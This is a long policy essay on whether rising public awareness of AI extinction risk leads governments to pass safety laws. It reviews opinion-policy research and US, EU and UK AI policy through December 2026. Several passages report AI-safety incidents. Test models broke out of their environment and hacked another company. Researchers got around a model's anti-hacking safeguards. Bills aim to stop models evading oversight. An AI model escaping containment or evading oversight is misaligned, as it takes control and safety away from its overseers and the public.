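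The 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* disaster in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers and released more than ten times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, which had led to a major safety law. The House passed a drilling safety bill that July, but the Senate never voted on it. The Obama administration did reorganise the regulator and tighten drilling rules, which it could do without Congress. The main law that followed the disaster, in 2012, set out how to divide the fines. The amount of harm therefore doesn't determine by itself whether Congress passes a major safety law. Two spills are too few to show why the outcomes differed, and the parties were also much further apart on energy by 2010.

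### How often policy follows opinion

The most direct evidence for the fourth premise comes from studies comparing what the public wanted with what governments did. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) used American survey questions repeated between 1935 and 1979 to identify 357 significant shifts in opinion, then checked policy up to a year after each shift. Policy had moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases and in the opposite direction in 22%. In nearly all the others, it hadn't moved. The figure people usually quote, 66% agreement, leaves those cases out and compares with the 50% expected by chance.

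Policy and public opinion matched most closely for large, lasting shifts on salient issues. When opinion moved by 20 points or more and policy also changed, they moved in the same direction about 90% of the time. Shifts of that size are rare, though. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) covered 1,128 survey questions that pollsters had asked at least twice. Opinion moved by less than 6 points on 58% of them. Only 13% of the significant changes were as large as 20 or 30 points, and those usually took many years. Awareness of a new risk can triple in three or four years, but the public's views on what the government should do seldom change that fast.

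Burstein (2003), in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, reviewed 30 studies. Public opinion had a detectable effect in about three quarters of the tests, and an effect large enough to matter for policy in at least a third. Burstein concluded that salience, meaning an issue's importance to the public, strengthens the effect. Only a minority of the studies measured salience, so the review is better evidence that salience strengthens the effect than of how much it does so.

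*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) estimated public support for 39 policies in each of the 50 US states. State policy strongly reflected differences in opinion, but it agreed with the majority only about half the time.

Those two results sound contradictory, but they measure different things. Researchers often write the relationship as

Policy = α + β × Preferences + e

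where β is responsiveness, meaning how much policy changes as support rises. The baseline α shows whether governments provide more or less of a policy than people want, and e stands for everything else. Imagine that every state adopts a policy as soon as support reaches 65%. Policy then depends entirely on opinion, yet in every state with support between 50% and 65% the majority doesn't get what it wants. A campaign in such a state could win over most voters and still have some way to go.

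Lax and Phillips found that salience was among the three largest influences on how often the majority got its way, along with term limits and how professional the legislature was. But Matsusaka, in *Popular Control of Public Policy*, looked at ten high-profile issues across the 50 states and found that the majority's choice prevailed only 59% of the time, nine points more than under random policymaking. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, an update of Lax and Phillips's work covering seven prominent health and immigration policies, found that agreement between policy and majority opinion had improved, and that states were more likely to bring a policy into line when the majority was large. On this evidence, prominence makes the public's wishes more likely to prevail, but a narrow majority on a prominent issue still has close to an even chance of getting its way.

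Nearly all these figures may be too high. They are based on questions that pollsters chose to ask, and pollsters ask about issues in the news, where politicians have most reason to follow public opinion. Burstein himself argued this in a 2006 article, *Why Estimates of the Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy Are Too High*. *Democracy's Denominator* started instead from hundreds of issues on the American national agenda between 1947 and 2000, and found little or no relationship between opinion and policy across them. This is a serious objection to the idea that governments generally do what people want. It matters less for an issue that is already prominent, because most issues on any such list are obscure and voters don't press politicians about them.

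The best recent evidence points the other way. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, reanalysed data on 1,779 proposed policy changes that American pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page famously used these data to claim that policy ignores average earners. Enns argues that the data can't support that claim, partly because middle-income and affluent Americans want nearly the same things. He instead examined how the preferences of the public as a whole and the positions of 43 prominent interest groups related to which proposals took effect within four years.

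Enns put public support and the interest groups' positions on scales from 0 to 1. The coefficients were 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for groups with mass memberships. A coefficient of 3.11 means that going from the least to the most popular proposal multiplies the odds of adoption by e^3.11, or about 22. A proposal with a 10% chance of adoption at the bottom of the popularity scale would have about a 71% chance at the top, if the interest groups' positions stayed the same. The same move on the business scale would raise a 10% chance to about 54%, and on the scale for mass-membership groups to about 25%. The difference between the public and business coefficients is small enough to be due to chance. Enns adds that nobody can know whether this is the true model, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that public opinion has no effect once organised interests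 have taken a side.

### The public as a thermostat

Governments also affect what the public asks for. Wlezien, whose work on the meaning of "important problem" came up earlier, put this into one equation in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995):

R = P* − P

People's demand for more policy (R) is the level they prefer (P*) minus the level they have (P). If they want regulation at 60 on some scale and have 20, demand is 40. A law that raises regulation to 45 cuts demand to 15, even though people still want 60. If the government raises regulation to 70, demand becomes −10 and people start asking for less.

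Surveys rarely ask for P*, because most people couldn't say how many billions the army should get. They ask whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount, which is a rough measure of R. Researchers then estimate

R = a + b₁W + b₂P + e

where W stands in for whatever moves the preferred level. For defence, Wlezien used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union. If the public behaves like a thermostat, b₂ is negative: more policy, less demand. In 1980, more than half of Americans told the General Social Survey that the country spent too little on the military. By 1985, after President Reagan's build-up, only about 15% did. Soroka and Wlezien (2010), in *Degrees of Democracy*, found the same kind of reaction in the United States, Britain and Canada, though not on every issue. They also found that governments adjusted spending in response to earlier demand, which is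 the other half of a working thermostat.

A fall in public demand after a law passes may therefore mean that the law is working. But Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts that interest will fall even when the problem is unsolved, so the fall alone doesn't show that the law has worked. The equation also implies a danger for campaigners, because people react to the policy they think they have. In the example, suppose a weak law raises regulation from 20 to 25, but the public believes it has reached 50. Demand drops from 40 to 10, whereas an informed public's demand would drop only to 35. Wlezien and Soroka have found that action by one level of government can lower demand for action by another, so a state law may reduce pressure on Congress.

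People may not follow policy closely. On issues where the American parties regularly take opposite sides, a voter can guess the direction of policy from who is president. Opinion may then shift back and forth when the presidency changes parties, even if few people notice any particular law.

### Does attention cause the policy?

A match between opinion and policy doesn't prove that one caused the other. An attack on American forces, for example, makes the public more willing to support a military response and also changes what generals advise. Politicians can also influence the public. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey, in *What Moves Public Opinion?*, found that the content of television news accounted for much of the change in Americans' policy preferences between surveys. News commentators, experts and popular presidents tended to move opinion towards their own positions, while interest groups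 tended to drive it away. Lenz (2012), in *Follow the Leader?*, used repeated interviews with the same voters and found that many first chose a politician and then adopted the politician's views. If a president wins the public over to a plan and then enacts it, a researcher who only counts matches will wrongly credit public opinion for the policy.

One answer is to look at whether opinion or policy changed first. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, though they warned against assuming that democratic responsiveness "pervades American politics". Caughey and Warshaw (2018), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, used data on the American states from 1936 to 2014. The more liberal a state's public was, the more its policies moved in a liberal direction in later years. Much of this happened without a change of party, as politicians already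 in office adapted. Policy changed slowly, with small steps adding up to large shifts over many years. This could still be consistent with the bursts that Baumgartner and Jones describe, because Caughey and Warshaw combined many policies into a single score, and sudden changes in individual policies can look gradual when combined.

Even when public attention rises before policy changes, a third cause may have moved the public first and governments later. To rule this out, researchers need cases where attention varies for reasons unrelated to the problem. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007, *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*) used the Olympic Games as such a case, examining about 5,000 natural disasters around the world between 1968 and 2002. Disasters that happened during the Olympics got less American news coverage, and the United States was less likely to send relief. A disaster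 during the Games had to kill about three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. The Games don't affect how badly disaster victims need help, so the coverage itself must have mattered. However, disaster relief is one of the easiest decisions governments make, because the programme already exists, the sums are small, and an ambassador can release the first money.

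Another test comes from the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, whose supporters held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared places where it rained that day with otherwise similar places where it stayed dry. Dry places had bigger rallies and later gave Republicans more votes, and their members of Congress voted more conservatively. Public attention changed how legislators behaved in this case, but it came from people who turned up, met each other and went on organising.

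Public attention can lead a government to act, but the party in power may follow its own view of the problem rather than the campaigners'. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) estimates how shootings affect state gun policy, using the fact that nobody can predict which state will have the next one. In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in that state introduced about 15% more gun bills, but the number of enacted laws that tightened gun rules did not increase significantly. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened the rules roughly doubled.

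These natural experiments are good evidence that public attention sometimes causes policy change. They support the third premise quite strongly, but the fourth only in favourable conditions. Researchers can test a narrower part of the causal chain by giving information to legislators at random, but they can't randomly assign national attention to issues to measure its effect on which laws pass.

### When salience should matter most

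*A forum on representation and responsiveness in public policy* (Ryan 2026) introduces an essay in which Wlezien divides the conditions for responsive government into demand and supply. On the demand side, people need preferences, some idea of what the government is doing, and a willingness to judge politicians by it. A reply to Wlezien, *In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want*, details the supply side. Representatives must perceive the public's wishes correctly, have incentives that outweigh their own preferences and other pressures, and be able to act despite tight budgets and legal or political barriers. Few issues meet all these conditions. Public attention should help an issue most when the demand is simple, a proposal is ready and few people can block it.

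The American "do not call" list met all three. By September 2003, people had registered about 50 million telephone numbers to stop sales calls. On 23 September a federal judge ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had no authority to run the list. Two days later the House voted 412 to 8, and the Senate 95 to 0, to give it that authority. Telemarketing companies had lobbyists and had sued, but voters understood the demand, the list already existed, and few legislators wanted to defend the calls.

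A simple demand helps because it leaves politicians little room for interpretation. If voters want "something done" about a complicated problem, a legislator can satisfy them with almost any bill. In *Presidential Approval and Legislative Success*, Canes-Wrone and de Marchi argue that a president's popularity helps to pass bills when the issue is both salient and complex. They reason that voters have few firm opinions on complex questions, so legislators look to the popularity of the president who is asking. Public attention to a complicated subject may therefore strengthen whichever leader has a plan, whether or not the plan is good.

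Having a proposal ready matters because public attention can fade before a new law is drafted. Congress could act within seventeen months of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill because it had already spent fourteen years working on the details. A law can also fail later because of its details. Statutes are often general, and officials fill in the rules after most voters have stopped paying attention, while the affected companies still have strong reasons to follow the process.

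Veto points can defeat a demand even when it is simple and ready. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people, 20 of them young children, at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. In polls, around 90% of Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. In April 2013 a bipartisan amendment to extend the checks got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed.

Political scientists disagree about whether more veto points always make government less responsive. Wlezien and Soroka (2012), in *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link*, found that spending followed public opinion more closely in systems where the executive and the legislature check each other, perhaps because each can correct the other's mistakes. For example, American presidents' defence budgets followed opinion over time, and Congress then brought them closer still. Coalition governments, by contrast,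 were slower to respond between elections. But governments have to pass a budget every year, so the people with vetoes have to agree on a figure. A legislature doesn't have to pass a new safety law, so opponents can block one by delaying it.

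## What governments did as attention to AI risk rose

Research on other issues suggests that rising attention brings hearings and bills fairly quickly, but laws slowly or not at all. AI policy in the United States has followed that pattern so far. Between April 2023 and August 2026, the share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of human extinction rose from 12% to 34%. Members of Congress held hearings and wrote many bills, but by early December 2026 they had not passed a law on frontier AI safety. The existing binding rules came from a few states and from presidents acting without Congress.

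The table lists the main government actions, each with the Existential Risk Observatory's most recent awareness figure at the time. American lawmakers tend to write about "catastrophic" risk rather than extinction, so an action counts in the fifth column if it covers AI escaping human control or helping to cause mass deaths.

| Date | Action | Step reached | Binding? | Extinction-level risk? | Latest awareness figure |
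|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive | Hearing | No | In part | 12% |
| October 2023 | President Biden's order on AI | Executive order, until January 2025 | Yes | In part | 12% |
| September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Legislature passed it, governor vetoed it | No | Yes | 15% |
| July 2025 | Removal of a ban on state AI laws | Senate floor vote, 99–1 | Left states free to act | No | 15% |
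| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Enacted law | Yes | Yes, through disclosure | 15% |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Enacted law, in effect from January 2027 | Yes | Yes, through disclosure | 24% |
| June 2026 | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Enforcement, lifted within weeks | Yes | No, hacking | 24% |
| July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | No | Yes | 24% |
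| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence | Bill | No | Yes | 34% |
| September 2026 | Data centre electricity bill | House floor vote, 417–3 | Barely, even if enacted | No | 34% |
| November 2026 | Local votes on data centres | Limits won 40 of 41 | Mostly | No | 34% |
| December 2026 | SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | No | Yes | 34% |

Binding safety rules don't become more common towards the bottom of the table, as they should if low awareness were the main obstacle. Biden's order came when awareness stood at 12%, and California's law when the latest figure was 15%. This is an imperfect test, because laws take time to pass and the alarm of 2023 probably contributed to California's. A national sample of 300 people is also weak evidence about voters in California. But nothing in the record suggests that governments were waiting for awareness to rise further before they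 acted.

### Hearings, an order and a veto

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. Two weeks later Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Senators held more hearings, and that autumn they hosted nine closed meetings with executives, researchers and campaigners, but Congress did not pass a law on frontier models.

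In October 2023, President Biden acted without Congress by issuing an executive order. It used a 1950 defence law to require companies to report when they were training the largest models and to share the results of their safety tests. It did not give anyone the power to stop a release. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. An executive order avoids nearly all policy friction because it needs only the president's signature, but a later president can revoke it the same way.

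Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that the bill applied only to large, expensive models, so it could miss dangerous smaller ones, and that it didn't consider whether a model was used in a risky setting. He signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, on subjects such as faked images.

### State laws, and the attempts to block them

Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters and to keep the ability to shut their models down. SB 53 requires much less. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, on the understanding that the legislature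 would amend it to resemble California's law. The version legislators passed in June would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

These laws are binding and cover loss of control, so they are the best American evidence for the last two premises of the awareness claim. But they are weak, because a company that published an honest account of a dangerous model could still release it.

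Congress nearly blocked most state AI laws for ten years. In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a tax and spending bill that included the ban, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Senate vote, which campaigners often cite, is weak evidence of support for rules on frontier AI. Many opponents of the ban were worried about children's safety, musicians' rights or the powers of the states, and a compromise with a shorter ban had collapsed hours before. Even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it was clear the ban would fail.

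In December 2025 Trump tried another route, ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, and this one doesn't seem to have deterred states much. Six months later they were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that combined federal safety rules with preemption of some state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the terms. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish how they handled catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of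 more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to cover the risk of a model getting around human oversight inside the company. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people used them.

Safety groups wanted the duties without the preemption. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn today's minimum standards into a maximum. His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it did too little to justify limiting what states can do.

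The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, also from Obernolte and Trahan, which would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on audits, incident reports and disclosure. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws. This met the safety groups' main objection. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, but he and Trahan are still talking. A sponsor may therefore lose Republican support by giving up preemption, or lose the people who most want a safety law by keeping it. More public awareness would not obviously settle this, because both sides already know about the risk.

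### An incident in July

The administration had meanwhile shown that it could act quickly. In early June Trump set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. Later that month the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By Anthropic's account, officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls within the month. The US government had in effect switched off a frontier model for a short time, because of a report that reached officials rather than pressure from voters.

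In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency, including a loss of control. A company that ignored such an order could have to pay $20 million a day.

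This is about as fast as a legislature can respond to a focusing event, but the bill might not have covered the July breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Officials would still have some room to define the details.

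The bill's terms leave another gap. A system is covered if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, this would exempt a brand-new model, which has not yet earned anything, even though new models are the ones whose behaviour people understand least. A committee could quickly fix both problems if it took up the bill, but at the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

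### September: alarm without a vote

By mid-September AI safety was on Congress's agenda. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers. Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits, but Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor.

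On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI companies must slow down. Altman agreed the same day, and Elon Musk added his support. Three AI bills were waiting in the Senate that week, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*: a kill switch bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican; a bipartisan safety bill from Josh Hawley; and a bill from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. Only Sanders's bill, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, is meant to stop the technology rather than supervise it. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

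Members of Congress from both parties told the Associated Press that they expected no AI legislation to pass. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" after listing other unfinished business, including a budget.

Warner's rule is close to Birkland's account of disasters. In July, a model broke out and attacked a real company, much the sort of warning campaigners had predicted for years, but nobody died and few people could see any damage. Perhaps Congress needs something worse before it acts. Or perhaps the incident moved the subject up the agenda without changing the veto points, as such events usually do.

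The Senate's main negotiations gained momentum and then stalled within three weeks. On 10 September Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce a bill within days. By 15 September they were discussing a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A day later Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that essentially no time was left before the midterms. On 29 September the same reporters, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, wrote that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat negotiating with him, both said their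 committee would not act before the election. Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement and said he was frustrated.

Several committees had a claim on the subject, which made it harder to pass a bill. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were separately pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill. Their AI Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy test models, while the Kill Switch Act gives the power to Homeland Security, and Cruz and Klobuchar's talks centred on Commerce. The choice of agency helps determine which committee handles a bill, and that committee's chair can ignore it. Supporters can spend months disagreeing about which agency should be able to stop a dangerous model, even when they agree that one should.

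While the Senate stalled, Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (The White House, 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*). The administration announced an accord with the industry the same day, and Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. In October Trump unveiled a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

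Some of this was public relations, but in early December the task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Congress has passed nothing to back that deadline. If companies meet it anyway, the administration will have achieved through pressure one of the main goals of the stalled bills, but a later president could drop the demand as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

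### A new Congress, and the old one's last weeks

On 3 November Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January. AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), and voters had many other reasons for their choice. The result still changes who schedules votes. Lieu, for example, will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House.

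Forecasts for 2027 differ mainly over whether Trump would sign an AI bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that any bill will have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Democrats would need many Republican votes to override it. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*, predicted that a bill on frontier AI would pass early in 2027 and that Trump might sign it. The administration's behaviour supports both views. Trump has rejected calls for regulation, but his officials have blocked two models and are now demanding audits.

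Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, offers a more discouraging comparison. From 2018, Congress spent about four years angry at social media companies. It summoned Mark Zuckerberg, received tens of thousands of pages of internal documents from a whistleblower, and produced a 450-page report on competition. The effort had support in both parties, but the only law that resulted was a ban on TikTok that nobody enforced. Newton blames this partly on the fact that people never agreed on what "safe" meant, and sees the same confusion over AI, where one word covers teenagers' mental health, jobs and engineered viruses. This is one case, chosen for its resemblance to AI, but it shows that years of attention and hearings can leave federal law almost unchanged.

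The proposals have at least become more specific. The outgoing Congress sits until January, and by 4 December three serious bills on frontier AI were in circulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

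- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.
- The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them even internally. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities, and could insist on human oversight of AI systems that do AI research.

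The SAFE draft is much closer to what people worried about extinction have been asking for than anything Congress considered in 2023, and one of its three House sponsors is a Republican. Hashim and colleagues, who are sympathetic to such laws, point out that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. They also report that the week's hearings were largely about whether Nvidia's chips had reached China. Committees have limited time for AI, so hearings on a chip scandal leave less time for other AI issues.

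Lieu wants his Kill Switch Act passed before the session ends. If it isn't, that will be little evidence of whether Congress will act in 2027. Only around one bill in fifty becomes law in a recent Congress, and even after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, a statute took seventeen months. The same interval after the July incident would end in December 2027. Since July, attention has improved the bills faster than their chances of passing. Members went from general statements to detailed text in about five months, but held no floor vote on any of the bills.

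### Why data centres were easier

Lawmakers and voters did act on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. On 16 September, in the same week that members were telling reporters nothing would advance, the House passed a bill on data centres' electricity costs by 417 votes to 3. On 3 November, voters sided against data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

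Public priorities can't explain much of the difference, because very few voters in the election surveys ranked either data centres or AI as their top issue. The two data centre successes also have different explanations.

The House bill passed easily because it did little. *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs* (Gold, 2026) explained that the bill tells state regulators to *consider* making data centres pay for the extra costs of their power. Regulators could refuse, because Congress can't force states to follow federal standards when they set electricity rates. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) called the bill "relatively toothless". Technology executives had already made a similar promise at the White House. Analysts quoted in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) expected the bill to "largely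 reinforce" what states were already doing, and doubted that the Senate would pass it before the midterms.

The bill gave members something to show voters. The House was leaving Washington that day until after the election, and the bill's Republican sponsor, Gabe Evans of Colorado, held one of his party's most vulnerable seats. When reporters asked House Republicans what they were doing about AI safety, some pointed to this bill, which has nothing to do with it. Members who feel pressure to "do something about AI" can respond with a bill about electricity, which weakens the premise that the resulting rules will address extinction risk.

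The local votes had real effects. According to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, voters approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 measures that favoured development. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Only nine of the 41 contests were explicitly non-binding. Ohio held 21 of the 41, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, so the results partly reflect one state. Places that vote on a data centre are also likely to be places where people are already angry about one.

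Even so, local voters had several advantages over campaigners for a frontier safety law.

The most obvious difference is that a federal bill must clear more hurdles than a local ballot measure. A ballot measure needs a majority of those who vote in one election. A federal bill must pass a committee and a floor vote in each chamber and then get the president's signature, which makes five hurdles. To illustrate with invented numbers, a proposal with an 80% chance at each hurdle would have an 80% chance of passing on a local ballot and a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance as a federal bill. At 60% per hurdle, the chances would be 60% and 8%. Real hurdles are not independent, since a bill popular enough to clear one is more likely to clear the next, so the true gap is smaller, though still large.

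The demand was also simple. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, emphasises electricity costs and local control, and Trapnell adds water, land and noise. People could see the site, and towns had used zoning rules and moratoriums for generations, so nobody had to create a regulator or devise tests. Lawmakers drafting the frontier bills, by contrast, have to specify which models are dangerous, how to identify them, and who decides.

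The last advantage, and the hardest for campaigners to copy, is that a town that doesn't want to live next to a data centre can get what it wants by banning it, even if the company builds in the next county. But a frontier model that escapes control is just as dangerous to the people of Conneaut, Ohio, if it was trained elsewhere. A local ban may raise costs and slow construction a little, but Newton expects AI companies to move their data centres to other states or countries. Protection from extinction requires rules wherever companies build frontier models, so it depends on the national and international bodies that find it hardest to act.

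### Europe and Britain

Fewer veto points might make the difference, then, and other countries offer a rough check.

The European Union has the strongest binding law. Its AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024, and since August 2025 developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of these risks. Luck played a large part in the timing. The European Commission had proposed the act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, so when public attention opened what Kingdon calls a policy window in 2023, legislators could add rules for general-purpose models to a bill that was already moving.

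Pressure has since shifted toward loosening the act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay did not cover the duties on frontier developers, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine them. It is unclear whether it will use that power against an American company, and the French think tank CeSIA's doubts about officials' will to enforce the act apply most strongly here.

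Britain also delayed regulating AI, even though its government didn't face American obstacles such as a filibuster or a hostile governor. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and then won a majority of more than 170 seats, but its government kept postponing the bill. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration, and that they worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies. Ministers were aware of the risk, since Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023 and had set up a government institute to test frontier models.

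## Attention that fades, and the nuclear freeze campaign

If a government keeps postponing a law, as Britain's has done, voters may soon be worrying about something else. Campaigners could raise awareness of AI extinction risk and still get no law if public interest fades within a year or two, because few voters would be paying attention by the time a bill was ready.

Attention decay is a fall in an issue's salience while the problem remains. The year 2000 computer bug disappeared from the news in January 2000, but this wasn't attention decay, because programmers had fixed most of the faulty systems. It also isn't attention decay when people ask for less regulation because a new law is working. Salience is relative, so attention to an issue can decay even if nobody has become less worried about it, because a war or a recession can worry people more.

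### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of how public attention fades is *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the American economist Anthony Downs. He thought that public alarm about most domestic "crises" followed a regular five-stage cycle of interest and boredom more than changes in actual conditions.

1. *Pre-problem.* The problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public isn't paying attention.
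2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* Dramatic events, such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967, alarm the public. People also feel confident that the country can solve the problem quickly if it tries.
3. *Realising the cost.* People learn that a solution would take a lot of money and require sacrifices from large groups. Smog, for instance, comes partly from cars that millions of people like to drive.
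4. *Gradual decline.* Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. Meanwhile, another issue is usually having its own alarmed discovery.
5. *Post-problem.* The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals, but still more on average than before its discovery.

The level at which attention settles matters a lot when a legislature is slow. Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. If attention peaked at 100 and then halved every six months, it would be down to 14 after 17 months. If attention instead fell towards a floor of 30, halving its distance from the floor every six months, it would still be at 40.

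Downs thought that only some issues went through the cycle, and that these generally had three features. AI extinction risk has some of the features more clearly than others.

Downs reasoned that people stop paying attention to problems that don't hurt them directly. He had in mind problems such as poverty and unemployment, which usually affected less than 15% of Americans. His reasoning seems to apply to AI extinction risk too, even though extinction would affect everybody, because nobody has been hurt by it yet. This makes it easier to forget than poverty, which millions of people experience every day.

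The problem comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. This applies to AI because developers and their investors profit from more capable models, and many people who say they fear AI also find it useful.

One of Downs's conditions for attention to fade is that the problem isn't exciting in itself, or has stopped being exciting. He observed that riots held the public's attention while they were on television every night, and that interest in their causes dropped when the coverage stopped. Of his conditions, this one fits AI least well. Companies keep releasing new models for reporters to cover, and film-makers have for decades told stories about machines that escape control. Warnings about extinction fit it better, because the tenth open letter from worried scientists is less newsworthy than the first. Downs's theory therefore gives some reason to expect interest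 in extinction risk to fade between incidents, but little reason to expect AI itself to leave the news.

### What a peak leaves behind

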